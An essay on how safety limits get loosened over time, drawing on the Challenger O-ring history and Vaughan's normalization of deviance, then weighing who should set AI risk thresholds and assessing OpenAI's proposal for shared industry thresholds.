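People rarely examine a test closely until it gives a result they dislike. Suppose a company tests 50 safe products and 50 dangerous ones, and the test is wrong about 10% of each group. Five safe products fail and five dangerous ones pass. If the company rechecks only the failures, it can find the five safe products and honestly correct the test for each. It will miss the five dangerous products that passed, so all its corrections will loosen the test.

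A change to a safety rule is also easier to defend as a correction than as a decision to accept more risk. American regulators described dropping the ALARA rule on radiation doses as "removing the ambiguity" and described the one-trial default for medicines as good statistics, although either change could allow more risk. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The phrase describes a correction, but readers have to compare the old and new texts to find out whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

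### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected no hot gas to touch them, so the original limit on heat damage was zero.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Thiokol moved away from that limit:

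- In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring. The review for the next flight did not consider it.
- In December 1982, NASA accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint flexed under pressure. Its rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver a week before a launch the following spring.
- In early 1984, after more damage, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%.
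- In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but it was damaged too.

After the last of these, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, then waived it for each of the six flights before the Challenger accident. He thought a weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

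Engineers can reasonably ask how much damage a ring can survive, but each answer became the new limit, and nobody stopped the flights when the damage reached nearly twice the calculated maximum. One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flight as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that never sealed.

### The night before the launch

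Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) on any earlier flight, and Thiokol's engineers had evidence that cold made the rubber slow to spring back. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In a bench test at 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

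On the evening of 27 January, the engineers recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy objected that this would "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the old ones. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, the company called the evidence on temperature inconclusive and recommended launching.

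Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready, so inconclusive evidence should have stopped the launch. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, also felt that Thiokol had been asked to prove it unsafe. Reversing the burden of proof was enough to change the decision, even though nobody had raised the acceptable risk of losing a shuttle.

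Mulloy had some grounds for his objection. The figure of 53°F was only the coldest temperature NASA had tried, and soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. But he read the existing minimum of 40°F as applying to the average temperature of the propellant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, pointed out that so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The engineers were therefore correcting a poor measure, which made the limit stricter.

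The engineers could have made a stronger case from the flight records. The managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, and saw no pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage to the main booster joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

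### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The commission blamed flawed decision-making and poor communication. Richard Feynman, a physicist who served on it, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, because NASA lowered its standards each time it got away with a launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her own research expecting to find misconduct, but the documents changed her mind, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

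After 13 months, Diane Vaughan discovered that actions she had thought violated NASA's rules actually complied with them. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that an exception had been granted after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. She concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

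Vaughan called the process that led to the Challenger launch the normalization of deviance. Engineers first treated unexpected damage as a warning, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight turned that decision into a precedent, so they judged the next damage against the last damage they had accepted. This is how the paradox of the heap works in practice. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped produce the earlier approvals.

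She gives two reasons why nobody broke the cycle. Engineers and managers had learned to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. Detail was also lost as information moved up to senior reviewers. After the coldest flight before Challenger, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely, but the top-level review received only one page on the O-rings, which did not mention temperature.

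The philosopher Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected that the word "mistake" hides who was responsible. He cited Vaughan's own statement that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system. NASA had also chosen Thiokol although its booster design ranked last of four on engineering. Allinson argued that obeying the rules did not excuse keeping the engineers' warnings from senior officials and the crew. He also cited Feynman's reply to NASA's claim of a safety margin. Feynman said that a bridge does not have a safety factor of three if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

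Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted damage well, since it is hard to believe that dozens of engineers knowingly gambled with a crew's lives on flight after flight. It works less well for the people who had recognised the danger. She argues that Boisjoly was using a standard NASA category when he warned of a "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo. But in the same memo he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not standard wording. By the night before the launch, the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and several managers knew it, so Allinson is right that those managers made a choice.

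Punishment may deter a manager who knows that a launch is too risky. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* argues that it won't deter people who think they are doing their jobs properly. NASA replaced many managers after Challenger, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had again grown used to a known problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* called Vaughan's book on Challenger prescient.

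### Records that separate a correction from a rescue

Outsiders can check when someone proposed moving the line, even though they can't know a manager's motives. If the proposal came before the product's results, it is unlikely to have been an attempt to help a failing product pass. The record should therefore show who first asked for the change, when, and which results they had seen.

The organisation should also report the product's result under both the old rule and the new one, and the results of earlier products under the new rule. A better measure will usually count against some products that passed as well as in favour of some that failed. If the new rule helps only the product awaiting a decision, an outsider has reason to be suspicious. Finally, the organisation should state how much risk it accepted before and after the change. If it calls the change a correction, the two figures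 should match.

NASA's records would have failed most of these checks. In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to McDonald to recommend closing the file on the O-ring damage, although their colleagues were still looking for a repair. Four days later McDonald asked NASA to close it. When the commission asked Russell why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the launch constraint out of the final reviews.

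### Four ways to change a line

How much an outsider can see when a line is moved depends on the procedure. Amending a treaty is the slowest, and a company editing its own policy is the fastest.

| Procedure | Speed | Openness | Ease of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own edit, with a changelog | Fastest: days or weeks | Fourth | Easiest |
| Agency guidance | Second: months | Third | Second easiest |
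| Public notice and comment, with court review | Third: often a year or more | First | Third easiest |
| Treaty amendment | Slowest: years | Second | Hardest |

An American agency may loosen a rule, but it has to give reasons that a judge can examine. Under a process called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites objections and answers the important ones. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down. In 1981 the federal road safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified the change, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

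Guidance comes with fewer protections, because it doesn't formally bind anyone and courts often decline to review it. An agency can also change its practice before the public has commented, as the FDA did when it announced the one-trial default in a journal four months before publishing draft guidance.

Governments negotiate treaties partly in private, but the texts are public and many parliaments have to approve them. Under a consensus rule, one state can block any change, but a state that wants a looser rule for itself can often leave the treaty. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

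Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its changelog lets outsiders find even small changes, such as the 2025 footnote that narrowed its security standard. But Anthropic lists marked-up copies only for minor updates, so readers had to compare version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause, with the old policy themselves. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, and Anthropic did publish its reasons, but nobody outside the company had a formal chance to object beforehand.

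### Remedies

The faster procedures in the table also make loosening easier. An organisation can avoid this by using a fast procedure to tighten a line and a slow one to loosen it. American law similarly forbids the Energy Department to weaken efficiency standards for household appliances. In 2004 a federal appeals court relied on this ban to stop the department from weakening a standard for air conditioners. But a ban also preserves mistakes, and a regulator that can never loosen a line may set a weak one to begin with. For medicines, a stricter standard isn't clearly safer, because it can keep a good drug from dying patients. Requiring stronger reasons or a larger majority to loosen a line is usually better than forbidding any loosening.

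Delaying a change until after the pending decision is the most direct way to stop people from moving the line to get the result they want. The landmine treaty has such a rule. A state can normally leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The rule did not stop Ukraine, already at war, from announcing in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead.

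The delay should apply only to changes that loosen a limit. A ban on all late changes would have supported Mulloy's objection to the 53°F limit. AI companies also need to define which models count as pending, because they nearly always have another model on the way. A company could, for example, apply a looser rule only to models whose training starts after the change.

Review dates fixed in advance make a badly timed change easier to notice, because a company that changes its rules between reviews has to explain why it couldn't wait. But regular reviews didn't prevent the Challenger disaster. Before every shuttle flight, NASA reviewers compared O-ring damage with what earlier flights had survived. Reviewers should also compare damage with what the designers originally expected, which for the O-rings was none.

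If the waivers had required outside approval, Mulloy could not have granted them himself. But outside approval helps only if the outsiders receive the full record. According to Vaughan, NASA's external safety regulators heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious. An outside approver who received the one-page summary would probably have approved the flight too.

Expiry dates stop an exception from becoming permanent by neglect. Mulloy's waivers each covered a single flight, but he kept renewing them. The expiry dates would have been a stronger check if each renewal had required new evidence and a more senior official's approval. By the third or fourth waiver, the decision would then have reached officials who had never heard of the launch constraint.

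### The case for a line that can move

Strict rules can also make people hide problems. Mulloy could impose NASA's constraint and still launch. If it had grounded the shuttle for months, he might never have imposed it, and there would have been one fewer warning on record. Similarly, Anthropic declared its research threshold met only after it had made the consequences of meeting it lighter.

Suppose engineers notice ten dangerous faults. If every report grounds the fleet for six months, they might report two, and NASA would repair both. If a report leads only to a week's review, they might report nine. The milder rule is safer if more than two of those nine reviews (about 22%) lead to a repair. If only one in ten reviews does, NASA repairs about one fault, and the stricter rule is safer even though engineers report fewer faults.

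When people can't revise an unworkable rule, they will look for exceptions or redefine its terms, and outsiders will find that harder to see than an open amendment. NASA's rules required a backup for the seal in the shuttle's booster joint, but the joint no longer had a reliable one. Enforcing the rules would have meant grounding the shuttle until Thiokol redesigned the joint, so officials signed a waiver instead.

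These are good arguments for mild first consequences and a workable way to revise a line, but they don't justify giving control of both to the person who wants to launch. A reported fault could automatically trigger a short outside review and put the launch on hold until the review ends. Engineers would lose little by reporting a fault, and the manager could not waive the hold. Under NASA's system, Mulloy imposed the constraint, judged whether the evidence satisfied it and signed the waivers.

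## Who should have the authority to draw the line?

Few people would defend the powers that NASA gave Mulloy, but it is harder to say who should have held them instead. Knowledge alone doesn't give someone the authority to decide. A surgeon understands the risks of an operation better than the patient does, yet the patient decides whether to have it. Whoever sets a threshold also needs legitimacy: the people who bear the risk must have good reason to accept the decision, even if they would have chosen differently.

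### The developer

The argument for letting an AI company decide is that it knows the most about its model, can act fastest, and has good reason to be careful because a catastrophe would ruin it.

The company has the training records, the test results and the logs of what users do. But Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold other relevant information, such as intelligence about who might misuse a model and where society is vulnerable. A company may know that its model could be used to plan an attack on a water system without knowing that a hostile group is looking for such a plan.

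Speed is an advantage of letting companies decide. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra within a day, and few agencies could match that. But speed matters much more for stopping a model than for releasing one, so a law could let a company stop its own model at any time and still require someone else's permission to release it.

The company would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a release would earn it $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the world $100 billion, including $20 billion for the company. By the break-even formula, the company would accept a risk of up to 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9%. If the rest of the public would gain $3 billion from the release, someone who counted everybody's gains and losses would accept only up to 5 / (5 + 100), or about 5%.

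### An expert agency

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They argue that companies whose products can harm outsiders have worse incentives and less legitimacy than regulators. They would accept thresholds set by companies only as a second-best option.

The point about incentives is sound, but it doesn't always favour a stricter limit. If the public stood to gain $20 billion in the same example, the limit for everybody together would be 22 / (22 + 100), or 18%, and the company's 9% would be too cautious. The argument also supports calling regulators more legitimate than companies, but not "most legitimate", because it doesn't compare them with anyone else. Voters can remove legislators but not an agency's staff, and the agency gets its powers from the legislature.

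An agency's skill helps more with measuring a risk than with deciding how much to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of risk limits in various industries and countries, in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Differences between the industries may explain some of that 100,000-fold range, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Measuring risk is also hard for an outsider. Companies have a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator may have to make its own, which takes a lot of expertise.

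Regulators may also be less independent than they look. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees shows how easily an agency can grow dependent on a company. Companies can also influence the rules before an agency exists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. Bores was the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political group with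 backers in the AI industry, had lobbied against his campaign for Congress.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to limit an agency's contacts with industry, but a poor reason to leave the decision with companies, because a company that sets its own limit already has the control that capture would give it.

Agencies can be too cautious as well. Officials who want to avoid blame will tend to refuse approval too often. They could be blamed if a model they approved helped a terrorist kill people, but nobody would know which patients had died because they blocked a model that would have helped chemists find a cancer drug. A law could counter this by requiring officials to publish an estimate of what the public loses from each delay.

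Finally, governments have interests of their own. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and a regulator under the same president might find it hard to hold back a model that the armed forces wanted. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders would reduce this pressure, but would also make them less answerable to voters.

### The people who bear the risk

A surgeon needs the patient's permission because the patient would suffer any harm. By the same reasoning, people a model could kill should have a say in its release, even if they never use it. Companies accept this in general terms. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive as wanting "people to deeply control the future".

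Getting literal consent from everyone affected is impossible, though, because a single refusal would block every release. A vote in a legislature is the usual substitute, but it binds people who voted for the losing side and gives foreigners no say.

Many voters also know little about AI. They can say how much danger they would accept in return for better medicines without knowing how a model works, but they need honest estimates of the danger and the benefit. They may also care about things that an expert's count of deaths leaves out. Fischhoff's participants, for instance, cared whether a risk was familiar and whether they could control it.

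The most practical objection to letting legislatures draw the line is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. That is a good reason not to have Congress approve each model or write test scores into law, but a weaker reason to keep it from setting the acceptable probability of a disaster, which doesn't have to change whenever models improve. Congress can also avoid the choice, as it did when it left "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents undefined.

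### Judges and international inspectors

Judges have no stake in a model's release, and they have to hear both sides and give reasons. But they can rule only on the cases that people bring. The developer and perhaps the government will be in court, but most of the people at risk will not. In a negligence case, judges also rule only after the harm has happened. Courts are better suited to checking whether an agency followed the law and considered the evidence, as the Supreme Court did over airbags. But an agency that fears losing in court may put off a rule it ought to make.

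The argument for an international body is that harm crosses borders. If a Californian company's model helps someone attack a hospital in Kenya, the victims had no vote in California or US federal elections. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested in 2023 that the world might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and impose restrictions.

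The IAEA has less power over safety than this comparison implies. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license power reactors, and the IAEA's safety standards are largely advisory. An AI authority that could stop a release would need more power than the IAEA has, and the countries with the leading AI companies would have to grant it. At the November talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia would not even accept a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

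Governments might agree more easily on how to measure capabilities and report incidents than on where to draw the line. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed that they agree on both methods. Doing so would give every country better evidence while leaving each to decide how to use it.

### What people said when asked

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in September and October 2024 to score 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part.

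| Who should set the thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, respondents agreed least with leaving thresholds to the companies. Nearly everyone agreed that conflicts of interest could affect how people set thresholds (1.54). Respondents wanted advice from researchers (1.43) more than from companies (1.12), the people most at risk (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute. To check whether a model had crossed a threshold, respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to governments (0.89) or the companies (0.79).

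These answers are clearer evidence against company control than for any alternative. The statement about a panel didn't specify who would appoint its members or what would happen if they disagreed. "Governments alone" is also not quite what Koessler and colleagues recommend, since a regulator can consult widely before it decides. The respondents were experts, nearly half of them from the United States or Britain, so the survey can't show what the public would consent to.

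A public consultation from July to October 2024 drew only 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Twelve of the 45 stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed that of public consultation.

The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held further discussions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that people from the nuclear and aviation industries met experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and several other organisations. They acknowledged that thresholds contain value judgements and that a numerical limit can hide them. They also wanted governments, developers, researchers, civil society and the public to keep working together on thresholds. The account lists two developers and an industry body among those present, but no group of ordinary citizens.

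### Dividing the authority

A government could give each job to whoever does it best. Suppose Congress sets the acceptable risk, an agency judges the evidence, and a separate safety board can stop a release. Congress allows each model a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. A company wants to release a model whose risk it estimates at 1 in 2,000. The agency's best estimate is 1 in 1,500, but it can't rule out a risk as high as 1 in 300.

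Congress may have made a mistake by setting a separate limit for each model. If ten models each carry a risk just under the limit, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 1 in 100. Congress could instead limit the total risk from all models, much as US rocket launch regulators replaced separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single one. Somebody would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

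The agency can fail by trusting the company's tests. If the company tested the model only with its filters on, and a thief could run it without them, all three estimates may be too low. The agency can also fail by reporting only its best estimate of 1 in 1,500. Leaving out the possibility of 1 in 300 would make the board's decision look easy.

Even when the board has the full range, it needs to know who bears the burden of proof. It should stop the release if the company has to show that the model is within the limit, but it can't stop it if the board has to show that the model is over the limit. Congress may have meant the agency to settle this, while the agency thinks its job is only to report the evidence. The board might then conclude that it has no power to act, and the model would go on sale without anyone having decided that a possible 1 in 300 risk was acceptable.

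Congress could prevent this by assigning the burden of proof in the law and requiring the agency to publish its whole range. It would also need to decide whether a model may go on sale if the board misses its deadline. Allowing the sale would let a company get its model to market by causing delays. Forbidding it would let a hostile board block the model by doing nothing, so in that case the company should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

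A simpler plan would let three separate bodies each veto a release. If each missed 30% of dangerous models, together they would miss fewer than 3% (0.3³). But if each wrongly blocked 10% of safe models, together they would block about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). Both figures assume that the bodies err independently. If all three relied on the same company tests, and those tests failed to detect 20% of dangerous models, the three bodies would miss at least 20%. In that case, adding a second set of tests would protect the public better than adding a fourth veto.

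### The cost of holding back alone

Until governments create something like this, each company decides for itself, and a company that holds back may only let a less careful one take the lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

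Whether such a delay makes the world safer depends on how likely the rival is to take the lead. Suppose only the leading company's model can cause a catastrophe, and the chance that it does is 1% if a careful company leads and 3% if a careless one does. If the careful company has an 80% chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1.4%. The careful company could halve its risk to 0.5% by pausing. If the pause raised the rival's chance of leading from 20% to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 1.25%. If it raised that chance to 50%, the overall risk would rise to 1.75%. The pause reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of leading stays below 36%.

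The argument against pausing alone can therefore be correct, but it relies on a guess about rivals, and a company that wants to keep going has a reason to overestimate them. It also ignores the influence a careful company can have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and a practice that attracts staff is easier to copy than a pause that costs sales. Amodei also warned in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

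If competition keeps companies from stopping on their own, that is a reason to give the decision to someone who can stop them all at once. A national rule would stop rivals within one country, but the same problem exists between countries. Amodei gives the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as one reason not to halt development altogether.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

To address this problem, OpenAI wants rival developers to adopt the same thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, argues that there should be "evolving limits" on how far AI surpasses people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026).

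*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) gives more detail. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use several tests, including the model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

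Companies could compare perplexity scores fairly if they all used the same text and the same method of counting. But the score measures danger only indirectly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so the other tests would have to detect much of the danger.

The proposal places the burden of proof on the developer, which settles one important part of a threshold. As ai-today.org notes, it doesn't specify the first cut-off or the evidence that would pass the monitoring check. An agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause. A duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if someone could enforce it, so Downes goes too far in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But OpenAI wants the limits to change as confidence in safety grows, and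 without an outside reviewer, companies could raise them based only on their own confidence.

Rivals would also be setting their own rules. If five companies have to agree on a cut-off, the one that wants the loosest can refuse to sign anything stricter. The five could also choose checks that a smaller newcomer can't afford. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law unless a government permitted it.

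Industry rules can be useful when a regulator can also step in. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and inspects its members' plants. The companies had a strong reason to watch one another, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the power to close a plant, so safety did not depend only on the companies' agreement.

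OpenAI has asked for binding rules too. In September it said AI that speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. In *AI policy window*, the company also promised to start a voluntary effort with other developers "with or without government support".

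These positions are consistent if the voluntary thresholds are a stopgap that companies could agree on sooner than Congress could pass a law. The thresholds would be a poor substitute for a law. Congress could make the proposal binding by naming an agency to set the first cut-off, review the evidence and order a pause. OpenAI would answer Bores's complaint better by lobbying for such a bill than by issuing another set of principles.
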